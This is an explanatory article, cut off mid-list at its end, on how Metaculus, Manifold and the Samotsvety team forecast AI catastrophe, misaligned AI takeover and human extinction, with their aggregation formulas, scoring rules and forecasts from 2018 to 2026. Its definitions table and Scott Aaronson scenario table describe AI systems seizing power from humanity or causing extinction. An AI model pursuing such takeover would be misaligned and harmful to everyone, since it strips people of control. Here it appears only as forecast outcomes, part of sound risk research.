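# Metaculus, Manifold and Samotsvety forecasts on whether advanced AI turns out well

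## How the three sources produce a probability

Metaculus and Manifold are public websites where anyone can forecast future events. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters that grew out of a forecasting competition. Forecasters at all three have estimated how likely advanced AI is to turn out well or badly, starting on Metaculus in 2018. "Advanced AI" usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though the exact criteria depend on the question. The published figures range from about 1% to about 50%.

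Each of these figures starts as a set of personal judgements, which a formula or a market turns into a single number. The choice of formula matters a good deal. If five people put a risk at 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%, their median is 20% and their average is 36%. The wording of the question matters even more, because one question may be about human extinction and another about people losing power to machines.

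### Metaculus

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin founded Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of technologies like AI. Metaculus users stake no money. They compete for places on yearly accuracy leaderboards and for medals and cash prizes in tournaments. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, though, they forecast mostly because they like being right and contributing to a public resource. Users can propose questions, but moderators select and edit them. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, which means ruling on its answer, and they follow criteria written in advance.

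On Metaculus, a user answers a yes-or-no question by moving a slider to a probability, and the forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it. Metaculus publishes the community prediction, a median of the current forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. In Metaculus's example, Alex forecasts 80% and Bailey 60% on day one, so the community prediction is 70%. Cedar forecasts 20% on day two, and the community prediction falls to 60%. Bailey withdraws after day three, and the community prediction becomes 50%, the median of the remaining 80% and 20%.

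That example leaves out the weighting. The site ranks the standing forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the forecast with rank n a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 468 standing forecasts, roughly the newest 30 carry half the total weight. So a burst of new forecasters can move the probability on an old AI question quite a lot, even if no earlier forecaster has changed their mind.

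A median also ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. If Alex went from 80% to 99%, the median of the three would still be 60%. This keeps cranks from skewing the figure, but it also limits the influence of anyone who knows more. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic who complains that forecasters can't choose how much to stake, so someone who is guessing counts as much as an expert.

For years Metaculus also ran an aggregate called the "Metaculus Prediction". It gave more weight to users who had forecast well before, and it "extremised" the result, which Metaculus said was to correct for human biases. Extremising means pushing a probability towards 0 or 1, typically by raising the odds to a power above one. With a power of 1.5, for example, a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) becomes odds of 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. Metaculus' own model was more complicated, but extremising makes a small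 risk look smaller. Metaculus deprecated this aggregate in November 2024. Some of the AI figures published before then come from it, and they are not comparable with community predictions.

Forecasters get scores once a question resolves. The scores are built on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. This rule is "proper", which means that people maximise their expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Baseline score, one of the two main scores in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, rescales the logarithm so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. For a yes-or-no question this comes to:

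Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% earns +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no. A user who really believes 80% therefore expects +28 on average. Exaggerating to 90% raises the reward to +85, but it also deepens the penalty to −232, and the expected score drops to +21.

The other main score, the Peer score, compares a forecaster's log score with everyone else's on the same question. Since 2024, tournaments have divided their prize money in proportion to the square of each person's summed Peer scores. Both scores are averaged over the whole time a question is open, so forecasters benefit from forecasting early.

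Metaculus chose logarithmic scores partly because it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events. But the scores give forecasters little incentive to be accurate about very small probabilities. The site accepts forecasts as low as 0.1%, and someone who believes a risk is 1% expects about 92 points for forecasting 1% and about 90 for forecasting 0.1%. The incentive is weaker still for human extinction, since no one would be left to collect a score.

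### Manifold

Manifold, co-founded by Stephen Grugett, is a prediction market that uses play money called mana (M). New users get M1,000 free and cannot convert mana into cash. Manifold says they compete for "social prestige and a sense of progression". By July 2022, the company had received $1.5 million from the Future Fund and over $340,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both philanthropic funders, according to *Manifold Markets*.

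Unlike Metaculus, Manifold lets anyone create a market on any question and decide how it resolves. Creators may use their own judgement, and moderators overturn them only in exceptional cases. The resolution of a market on whether AI "goes well" may therefore depend on what its creator thinks "well" means.

Traders buy YES or NO shares. A YES share pays M1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a NO share does the reverse, so one of each is always worth exactly M1. Traders can deal with each other through standing offers. When no offer fits, they buy from an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of both kinds of share. *Designing prediction markets* derives a simple pricing rule for such a program:

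price of YES = NO shares in the pool ÷ (YES shares + NO shares in the pool)

The program also keeps the number of YES shares multiplied by the number of NO shares constant. *prediction_market*, a code library that implements Manifold's pricing algorithm, contains a tiny example:

1. The pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO shares. The price of YES is 2 ÷ 5, or M0.40, and the product is 6.
2. A trader pays M1 for YES. The program turns the M1 into one new YES and one new NO share, so the pool now holds 4 YES and 3 NO.
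3. To bring the product back to 6, the program hands the trader 2 YES shares. That leaves 2 YES and 3 NO.
4. The price of YES is now 3 ÷ 5, or M0.60.

The trader paid M0.50 per share, halfway between the old price and the new one, and will receive M2 if the event happens. The market's displayed probability has risen from 40% to 60%.

One mana moved the price by 20 points only because the pool was so small. With 300 YES and 200 NO shares, the same M1 would move it by about a quarter of a point. Thin markets are easy to push around, and a count of traders alone does not show how thin a market is. (The constant product is the simplest case. Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, written in 2022, describes a weighted version for markets whose creators pick a different opening probability.)

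The *Prediction Market FAQ* on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that the price can be treated as a probability because traders can profit from correcting a wrong one. If a share in tomorrow's sunrise cost $0.20, anyone could buy it and quintuple their money by morning. The same logic applies to less certain events. A trader who thinks an event is 60% likely buys YES shares while they cost less than M0.60, and one who thinks it is 45% likely buys NO while the YES price is above M0.45. The price settles when nobody with mana to spare still wants to trade, so it reflects how much people will stake as well as what they believe.

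This argument holds only if traders are willing to wait for their payout. Manifold makes waiting easier by offering interest-free loans against open positions, but the loans don't help traders who bet YES on human extinction, because they wouldn't be alive to collect if they were right.

### Samotsvety

Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland started Samotsvety as a team on INFER, a forecasting platform then called CSET-Foretell, where they took first place in 2020 and 2021. They later invited other forecasters with strong records, mostly from the public site Good Judgment Open, and added a few through social connections. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists members including a philosopher, a finance professional and a doctoral student in machine learning. Several members are superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy on past questions, mostly short-term ones. The AI forecasts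 carried no prize, but members have the group's reputation at stake, which also matters for business because Samotsvety takes consulting requests.

In 2022 Lifland surveyed Samotsvety about AI after a reader and the FTX Foundation, a philanthropic funder, separately asked for the group's forecasts. Eleven members contributed. Most had at least read *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. About five had some AI expertise. Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% of Metaculus' AI forecasters had prepared as thoroughly.

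The eleven members read the same report and discussed it together, so their opinions are not independent. The group also leans towards effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. To reduce this bias, Lifland calculated separate figures for the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining. Their figures for AI takeover and existential catastrophe were both lower than the full group's.

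Lifland's method was to drop the single most extreme forecast at each end and take the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. With forecasts of 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 95%:

1. Drop 1% and 95%.
2. Convert the rest to odds: 5% becomes 0.0526, 20% becomes 0.25 and 60% becomes 1.5.
3. Multiply the three odds, which gives 0.0197, and take the cube root, which gives 0.270.
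4. Convert back to a probability: 0.270 ÷ 1.270 is about 21%.

The plain average is about 36% for all five forecasts and about 28% for the middle three. So roughly half of the gap between 36% and 21% comes from dropping the highest and lowest forecasts, and the rest comes from working in odds.

With the geometric mean of odds, the pooled chance that something happens and the pooled chance that it doesn't always add up to 100%. The geometric mean of raw probabilities lacks this property. For the same middle three forecasts, it gives 18% for the event and 67% for its absence. Samotsvety (2024) still used it to pool six forecasts of a natural pandemic, ranging from 10% to 30%, into 22%, so the group does not always use its 2022 method.

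Not everyone accepts the geometric mean of odds either. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers two experts who say 1% and 10%, when you have no idea which to trust. The geometric mean of their odds gives about 3.2%. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is the average of their probabilities, 5.5%.

Which method is better depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they all read the same evidence with some random error, pooling odds is reasonable. If they hold rival theories and one is roughly correct, the plain average is more defensible. Samotsvety's answers on AI takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, which looks more like rival theories than random error. In the worked example, that would favor a number above 21%.

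### What the questions ask about

Forecasters use "catastrophe" for several different things, some of which contain others.

| Outcome | What has to happen | How it fits with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | The human population falls by at least 10% within five years | Contains near-extinction |
| Near-extinction | A global catastrophe goes on to cut the population by at least 95% within 25 years | Contains extinction, unless people die out very slowly |
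| Extinction | No humans remain | Always an existential catastrophe |
| Existential catastrophe | Humans go extinct, or humanity permanently loses its long-term potential even if people survive | Contains extinction and misaligned AI takeover |
| Misaligned AI takeover | AI systems with goals their makers did not intend permanently take power from humanity | Need not kill anyone |
| Good outcome | Advanced AI arrives and things go well, by the question's own test | Rules out existential catastrophe, but is not its opposite |

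A 60% chance of a good outcome does not imply a 40% chance of existential catastrophe, because the future could also be mediocre or advanced AI might never arrive.

The population thresholds come from Metaculus' Ragnarök series, in which later questions are conditional on earlier ones. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked about a global catastrophe from any cause. The community prediction in late October 2025 was 35%, from 413 forecasters. If such a catastrophe occurs, the forecast probability that AI would be the cause is 25%, from 468 forecasters (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*). If AI is the cause, the forecast probability that the population would fall by 95% or more is 30%, from 309 forecasters (Metaculus, *Ragnarök Question Series*, 2019). Both of these conditional forecasts are undated. Multiplying the first two figures gives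 just under 9% for a global catastrophe caused by AI, and multiplying all three gives about 2.6% for near-extinction. These products are rough because different people answered each question and their answers may not be consistent with each other.

An AI-caused catastrophe in this series also differs from a takeover. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* quotes criteria that require a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". On a natural reading, the criteria could cover a war that people fight with AI weapons but would exclude a bloodless takeover.

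The probabilities also depend on each question's conditions. Samotsvety's takeover question excludes worlds where another catastrophe comes before sufficiently advanced AI. Its 38% forecast of existential catastrophe assumes that someone develops AGI by 2070. If the chance of AGI by 2070 were 50%, worlds with AGI by then would add 19 percentage points to the overall risk.

A 1% chance of extinction by 2100 is compatible with a 25% chance of misaligned takeover by 2100, because the AI systems might leave people alive without power, or some people might survive past 2100. But anyone who accepts both estimates has to believe that a takeover by 2100 would have at most a 4% chance of killing everyone by then.

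## Forecasts from 2018 to 2023: Metaculus and Samotsvety

### The Ragnarök series

Tamay Besiroglu, who writes on Metaculus as Tamay, opened the first Ragnarök question on 11 October 2018. The series covers nuclear war, engineered pathogens, climate change, nanotechnology and AI, among other threats. That first question asks whether a global catastrophe will occur by 2100. The second, on whether AI would be the cause, opened on 13 October 2018, and the third, on whether the population would then fall by 95% or more, on 13 January 2019. The chance of near-extinction from AI is the product of the three answers:

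P(AI near-extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(AI is the cause, given a catastrophe) × P(95% fall, given that AI is the cause)

Forecasters disagree at every step, and multiplying their answers widens the disagreement. When 384 people had answered the second question, the community prediction on Metaculus was 30%, with a range of 10% to 66.6%. When 241 had answered the third, it was 45%, with a range of 13% to 86%. Someone at the low end of both ranges would think a global catastrophe has about a 1.3% chance of being a near-extinction caused by AI, while someone at the high end of both would put the chance at about 57%.

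Besiroglu (2019) published an overview of the results, *Ragnarök series*, on Metaculus and later kept a table of them on the Effective Altruism Forum. The first row below comes from an early version of that table, *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (Tamay), made when the series had nearly 2,000 predictions. By September 2023 it had about 5,000.

| Reading | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI near-extinction by 2100 | Near-extinction, given an AI catastrophe |
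|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, before June 2022 | 3.99% | 1.88% | 47% |
| 19 June 2022 | 3.06% | 1.56% | 51% |
| 24 September 2023 | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |

(The last column is the third divided by the second.)

The AI figures fell before they rose. Between June 2022 and September 2023 both roughly doubled, nearly all because forecasters came to think an AI catastrophe more likely; they barely changed their view of how deadly one would be. Over the same period, the forecast for a nuclear catastrophe rose from 1.87% to 2.86%, and the one for engineered pathogens fell from 2.21% to 1.52%. In the early version, nuclear war and pathogens were each at 4.18%, slightly above AI.

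AI's share is even larger in the near-extinction column. In June 2022 the AI figure was 1.56%, about five times the figure for all other causes combined. By September 2023 it was 3.39%, more than twelve times the rest. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two dates, which probably explains much of the rise. But the series also gained forecasters over that period, and some of the change may come from new people with different opinions.

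All of these figures come from the Metaculus Prediction, which weights forecasts by track record and gives much lower numbers than the ordinary community predictions. The September 2023 figures for near-extinction add up to 3.66% across all causes. When the weighted forecasts gave that total, the community predictions on the same questions implied 12.16%. Most visitors saw only the community figures, because Metaculus reserved the weighted ones for experienced users, who had to spend site points to unlock them.

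### Samotsvety's forecasts of September 2022

When Samotsvety discussed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, almost everyone seemed to give at least a 5% chance that such AI would disempower humanity by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. Lifland, who had expected a lot of scepticism, then surveyed the group, and Samotsvety published the results on 9 September 2022. "The five" in this table are the members who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before joining.

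| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if someone develops AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

Only the first two questions exclude worlds where another catastrophe comes first. The takeover question excludes those where it comes before what Carlsmith calls "APS" systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. The other three questions came from the FTX Foundation, which defined AGI, roughly, as AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap AI able to replace all human labour would. That is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI, so the exclusion is probably the main reason the group gave 81% for transformative AI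 and 73% for AGI. If so, the forecasts imply roughly a one-in-ten chance that another catastrophe comes first.

The 25% and the 38% look inconsistent at first sight. A takeover by 2100 has three more decades to happen than AGI by 2070, and yet it gets the lower number. The reason is that the 38% assumes AGI arrives and the 25% doesn't. To put them on a similar footing, divide the chance of takeover by the chance of transformative AI:

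25% ÷ 81% ≈ 31%

This assumes that takeover requires transformative AI, which seems fair. The remaining gap between 31% and 38% is easy to explain, because the 38% covers any existential catastrophe that AI causes and sets no deadline for the catastrophe itself. Lifland thought disasters other than takeover were a "non-negligible consideration", though he gave most weight to takeover. AGI by 2070 would also leave people less time to prepare than AGI in the 2090s.

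One published summary compared 25% with 38% directly and concluded that takeover made up about two-thirds of the AI risk. Lifland corrected it, saying that the right comparison is 31% with 38%, which makes takeover about 82% of the risk.

The same division shows that the five were more sceptical than the rest about the danger of transformative AI. They thought the technology itself slightly more likely than the whole group did, but 14% ÷ 86% is only about 16%, about half of the group's 31%.

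When readers asked why the ranges were so wide, one reply was that a narrow range would have been more worrying, because it would suggest that members were anchoring on each other. Individuals were also unsure of their own numbers. Lifland put the probability of takeover at 35% but could imagine ending up anywhere from 10% to 90% after more thought. Carlsmith wrote in his report that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

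### Why Samotsvety was so far above Metaculus

A reader of the September 2022 post pointed out that Samotsvety's 25% was about ten times the Metaculus estimate and asked whether forecasts of such risks deserve any weight. Samotsvety's figure was 8 times the estimate for AI catastrophe in Besiroglu's June 2022 table and 16 times the estimate for near-extinction.

Some of this gap comes from the difference between the questions, since a takeover need not kill anyone. But that difference can't easily explain all of it. Anyone who accepts both the 25% and the 3.06% has to believe that at most one takeover in eight would cause deaths on that scale by 2100. That view is coherent, but it assumes takeovers would be surprisingly mild.

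The choice of aggregate also affects the gap. For near-extinction in the series as a whole, the community predictions were about three times higher than the weighted ones. If the same ratio applies here, much of a tenfold gap comes from the difference in formula, leaving a disagreement of perhaps two to five times, depending on the outcome.

Lifland's explanation was that Samotsvety had done better work. He ranked sources by how much he would defer to them. Individuals with good judgement who had spent a great deal of time on the question, such as Carlsmith and the researcher Ajeya Cotra, came first. Samotsvety came second, followed by aggregates of superforecasters and then by AI experts with good judgement. He gave Metaculus little weight, mainly because the site rewards shallow forecasts on a huge number of questions, but also because anyone with an account can contribute. Sempere (2023),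 in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, made a similar complaint about the incentives and added that platforms pay forecasters badly or not at all, so few can afford to research questions in depth.

A decent reply is that the weighted prediction, which gave the low numbers, already discounts careless users. Lifland answered that the weighting had barely improved accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, the weighted prediction scored 0.438 at resolution, against 0.426 for the community prediction (higher is better). Another forecaster defended Samotsvety by arguing that Lifland alone did about as well as the whole Metaculus community, so a team of similar people should beat it comfortably. That is a reason to trust the team on ordinary questions, which resolve soon, but it is much weaker evidence about its forecasts for 2100. A superforecaster in the discussion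 noted that Samotsvety lacked Metaculus's diversity and more sophisticated aggregation, but thought careful effort mattered more than either.

Others suspected that the scoring contributed to the gap. Metaculus users had joked that the best strategy on an extinction question is to enter the lowest probability allowed. The counterargument is that almost nobody forecasting today will be alive and still care about their Metaculus points in 2100, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the expected gain in points. The joke may still have encouraged flippant answers, but it seems unlikely to explain much of the gap.

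A bigger problem for the preparation argument is that other well-prepared forecasters gave low estimates. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes how Good Judgment, the forecasting company behind Good Judgment Open, asked superforecasters to review the same report that Samotsvety had read. Their estimates were lower than Carlsmith's. Their median probability that permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would count as an existential catastrophe was 40%, so some of them disagreed about values or definitions as much as about AI.

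The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022, used the same threshold for a catastrophe as the Ragnarök series. The superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, close to Metaculus' 3.06%, while the tournament's AI experts gave 12%. These results also suggest that Samotsvety was the outlier among skilled forecasters, and selection is the most obvious explanation.

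Sempere, a member of Samotsvety, described the group in 2023 as "relatively bullish" on transformative change from AI and the institute's forecasters as more bearish. He used the contrast to show how much a forecast depends on which good forecasters someone picks. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) also worried that people find and spread arguments for doom more than arguments against it. He still considered the risk important, but he was uneasy about estimates like 80% by 2070.

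The separate figure for the five, 14%, is still more than four times Metaculus' 3.06%, so effective altruists alone do not account for the gap. But this comparison addresses only one kind of selection, because the five had also chosen to join Samotsvety. Several of them became more involved in effective altruism afterwards.

Much of the disagreement was about whether AGI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under nearly the same definition that the FTX Foundation had given Samotsvety. Samotsvety gave 32% for the next 20 years alone. When the superforecasters assumed AGI by 2070, their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled from 0.38%. It was still far below Samotsvety's 38% for existential catastrophe, though extinction is a narrower outcome.

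*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, finds faults with both groups. Samotsvety selected forecasters for their interest in AI, while the superforecasters lacked expertise in it and made predictions about the growth of training compute that soon proved wrong. This is a reason to trust Samotsvety more on when AGI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to trust it more on how dangerous AGI would be, because neither group's forecasts of that danger have yet had a comparable test.

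### The January 2023 update

Four months after the first forecasts, the research group Epoch asked Samotsvety for new ones. Members met on 21 January 2023, and *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) lists eight individual forecasts. On average, members gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. Their average probabilities for fixed dates were 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

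This time AGI meant a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try in good faith to unmask the machine and the human participants try to prove that they are human. The human participants must be better than 95% of the population at answering general and specialist questions, and they have access to experts. The machine passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants.

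One commenter objected that this test could come apart from anything that matters. Judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. Conversely, an AI could pass and have little effect, perhaps because of regulation or cost. Yagudin replied that the group knew the definition was imperfect and had told forecasters to read it "in spirit". That avoids silly edge cases, but it also means that the eight may have had somewhat different things in mind. (80,000 Hours lists the forecast under Metaculus' four-part definition of AGI, which includes robotics. Samotsvety didn't use that one.)

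Samotsvety described its earlier forecasts as "a bit lower" than the new ones, but the chance of AGI by the early 2040s rose from 32% to about 50%. The definition of AGI also changed, which makes the comparison less reliable. Members attributed the increase to having had more time to think, relying less on general base rates and more on imagining AI progress year by year, and spending a lot of time using the latest systems. The forecast for 2030 depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan, and members thought AGI by then would be roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict.

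Individual members' dates for a 50% chance ranged from 2034 to 2060. The median was 2038, but two late answers raised the mean to 2041. David Atkinson, who was adding the forecast to Epoch's literature review, fitted a smooth curve to each member's answers and pooled the curves. His pooled curve reached 10% in 2024 and 50% in 2043, so the 10% date is especially sensitive to the method.

It is now December 2026, the date by which the group gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving. A single forecast of 10% can't simply be right or wrong, since members expected AGI not to have arrived by now. Whether it has arrived depends on the reading. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described current models as "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". Being superhuman in many capabilities is not enough for the strict test, because a hostile judge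 will look for weak spots. On the looser reading, people could argue about it for years, and the group named nobody to settle the matter. Still, AI has advanced fast enough that one chance in ten by 2026 looks like a sensible forecast, much more so than the superforecasters' 13% by 2070.

The 2023 update covered only timing. Samotsvety lists no catastrophe forecast among its posts for that year, so it did not update its September 2022 figures of 25% and 38% while the Ragnarök figures doubled. Lifland later contributed to the AI 2027 project, whose forecast of a roughly 25% chance that superhuman AI coders arrive in 2027 is also about timing.

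The group returned to catastrophe in October 2024 with a different question: will AI cause more than a million deaths in any one year of the next ten? Six members answered 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%, and Samotsvety pooled them into 10%. One member put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it came and 20% if it didn't:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

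That member counted wars fought with AI, while others weren't sure whether to. The same event could also count under several headings, so an AI-designed bioweapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the Ragnarök threshold, and the question closes decades before 2100. The 10% therefore doesn't show that Samotsvety had become less worried than in 2022.

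## Forecasts up to 2026: Metaculus and Manifold

### The Ragnarök series since 2024

In October 2024, the month of Samotsvety's million-deaths forecast, 226 Metaculus forecasters gave a 68% chance that the human population would fall by 95% if an AI catastrophe occurred. That forecast has since dropped by more than half. Some later readings are undated, but they can be ordered by the number of forecasters, which only increases.

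| Reading | Global catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause | Population falls by 95% | AI near-extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| October 2025 | 35% | 28% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Newest | 35% | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |

(The last column multiplies the other three. The early 2025 figures come from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*. In the newest row, the 35% is from October 2025, the 25% from Metaculus in June 2026, and the 30% from some time after October 2025. Another reading from October 2025 had AI as the cause at 27%, which with the 30% would give 2.8%.)

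The implied chance of near-extinction from AI fell by about two-thirds in a year, mostly because forecasters came to expect an AI catastrophe to be less deadly. They also became less likely to name AI as the cause of a catastrophe, while the chance of a catastrophe from any cause rose slightly. Between 2022 and 2023, the estimated likelihood of an AI catastrophe had changed rather than its expected deadliness. The two periods don't form a single series because the earlier figures came from the track-record-weighted aggregate.

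Some of the drops were very sudden. In February 2025, Metaculus put the chance that AI would be the cause at 36.9%, with 380 forecasters. With 384 forecasters, it was 30%. Four new forecasters could move the forecast by seven points because Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight. If all 384 forecasts still stood, the newest four carried about a tenth of the total weight, and existing users may have updated as well. The deadliness forecast fell from 68% with 226 forecasters to 45% with 241, and the newest fifteen carried about 40% of the weight.

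The Metaculus median could also fall a long way because the answers were widely spread. Attributing any single drop to a piece of news would be risky. The lower level looks more reliable than the individual drops that led to it, since the deadliness forecast has stayed between 22% and 30% in every reading from August 2025 on, even as dozens of people joined.

Metaculus also asks when an AI catastrophe would happen, if one does. By early 2025, the median forecast had stayed between 2035 and 2037 for over a year. Forecasters thought the most likely individual years were 2027 to 2030.

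### Newer questions about extinction

A 95% fall in population would still leave about 400 million people. Two Metaculus questions from 2024 cover outcomes closer to extinction, and the forecasts on both are low.

The Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) wrote the first question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* The five years start when another Metaculus question, on the arrival of the first "general AI system", resolves. The forecast was 7% in early 2025 and 2% in October 2025, from 142 forecasters.

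*Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) sets a threshold close to the smallest population that can usually sustain a species in the wild (the median published estimate across species is 4,169). The fall counts only if it would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the preceding year. The Metaculus forecast was 1% in January 2025, from 44 forecasters, and 2% by October, from 76. Such a small change among so few forecasters is almost no evidence about whether the risk has grown.

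In January 2025 the average forecast was 19.1%, while the median was 1%. For both to be true, the more worried half of the forecasters must have averaged about 37%. Forecasters therefore disagreed widely, with many thinking the outcome nearly impossible and a sizeable minority thinking it a serious prospect.

Forecasters also think AGI is more dangerous if it comes soon. In early 2025 they put the existential risk at 50% if a general AI system arrived between 2025 and 2030, 29% for the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2060 and 8% for 2060 to 2100. Manifold traders seemed similarly worried about speed, giving a 32% chance of human extinction if anyone developed superintelligence by 2030. The 50% is hard to reconcile with a 7% chance of extinction within five years of AGI, unless forecasters expected most existential catastrophes to leave survivors or take more than five years.

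### Questions about a good outcome

Metaculus' *Will there be a positive transition to a world with radically smarter-than-human* (2020) doesn't settle until 2300. In October 2025, its community prediction was 50%, from 451 forecasters. A transition counts as positive if the dominant influence over history operates "under the direction of widely held moral ideals". A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* quoted this criterion, apparently in 2023, and also gave the forecast as 50%. He gave the Ragnarök deadliness forecast as 75%. That forecast later fell to about a third of that value, while the positive-transition forecast was 50% again in October 2025.

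The other 50% presumably includes not only doom but also outcomes in which a company or government uses AI to rule the world for its own benefit. People also tend to enter 50% when they have no idea, and having no idea would be reasonable for a question that resolves in 2300.

Both platforms also have a question on which of five AI futures described by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson will happen. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) had 220 forecasters, and Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* had 77 traders.

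| World | What happens | Metaculus, early 2025 | Manifold, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI runs out of steam and disappoints, somewhat like nuclear power | 12% | 10% |
| Futurama | AI brings an industrial-scale revolution but remains a tool | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | The same technology brings surveillance, job losses and entrenched inequality | 22.9% | 9% |
| Singularia | Autonomous AIs improve themselves and treat people as benevolent gods would | 19.9% | 38% |
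| Paperclipalypse | Autonomous AIs cause human extinction through hostility or indifference | 18.1% | 7% |

The two good worlds, Futurama and Singularia, add up to 47% on Metaculus and 74% on Manifold. Nobody can collect a winning bet on Paperclipalypse, which might discourage Manifold traders from betting on it, but most of the gap remains if we drop that world from both lists and rescale the rest. The good worlds then get about 57% on Metaculus and 80% on Manifold. Manifold traders were also much less worried about dystopia, even though many people would survive it and could collect on their bets.

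The deadlines differ too. Metaculus settles its question in 2050, while Manifold's moderators are supposed to settle theirs in 2150 by giving their opinions. To explain why Singularia is rated so much more likely on Manifold, I would put more weight on who happened to trade than on the deadline. One person put M2,000 into the Manifold market, whose total trading came to only about M10,000. The extra century might explain some of the gap because superintelligence has longer to arrive, but Paperclipalypse would have longer as well.

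Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety research who thinks extinction from AI is highly likely, started the Manifold market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*. Traders bet on what the reason will be, assuming the outcome is okay, so the prices don't measure how likely an okay outcome is. If the chance of an okay outcome were 10%, an explanation priced at 19% would have a 1.9% chance overall.

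The Manifold market counts an outcome as "okay" only if it achieves at least 20% of the value of the best possible future and people alive today don't die or suffer some other awful fate. A reader of *Manifold If okay AGI, why?*, the post that announced the market, asked why 20% should count as okay but 0.00002% should not. AI systems might keep nearly the whole galaxy and leave humanity a tiny share that could still be enormous by present standards. One trader thought that reaching 20% would be harder than making AI safe.

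In February 2026, when the market had 593 traders, the leading explanation for a good future, at 19%, was that training an AI on human data and then rewarding it for kindness "just works". Next, at 18%, was that progress is gradual enough for people to solve each problem before the next one becomes deadly. The explanations that alignment is easier than Yudkowsky predicts and that AI systems can do the alignment research themselves had 9% each. Together, these four explanations, in which the technical problem turns out to be manageable, had 55%. The two in which humanity deliberately delays or prevents powerful AI had 9% between them.

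The prices of individual options are unstable, even after about M370,000 of trading. In one option, early AGIs realise that they can't align their own successors, then work honestly with humans on the problem. Its price was 1.2% when the market had 559 traders, 11% at 582 traders and 1.3% at 593. One trader reported pushing a different option from 1% to 8% because of a personal theory about what superintelligences would value.

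### Extinction markets on Manifold

In early 2025, Yudkowsky's market on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 stood at 13%. A nearly identical market by another user, Martin Randall, stood at 5%. Markets with deadlines of 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all at 12% or 13%.

Extinction before 2060 also counts as extinction before 2150, so the later prices, taken literally, imply almost no additional risk between 2060 and 2150. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* takes them literally, but anyone who did so and also accepted Yudkowsky's 13% would have to believe that practically all the risk falls before 2030. More likely, few traders bother to keep such distant markets consistent.

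Prices have not risen much since. The market on extinction by 2100 that Dillard lists in *Manifold Creator* was at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders. According to a side market by Metastable in *Manifold Creator*, "Eliezer's AI doom market" was at 21% on 27 September 2023. In June 2026, traders gave a 12% chance that Eliezer's market would be above 21% in the third quarter of 2026.

The commenter who quoted the positive-transition question was defending a 14% chance of extinction before 2030 against the charge that it was absurd. He multiplied five Metaculus forecasts:

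1. Weak AGI arrives by the start of 2027: 50%.
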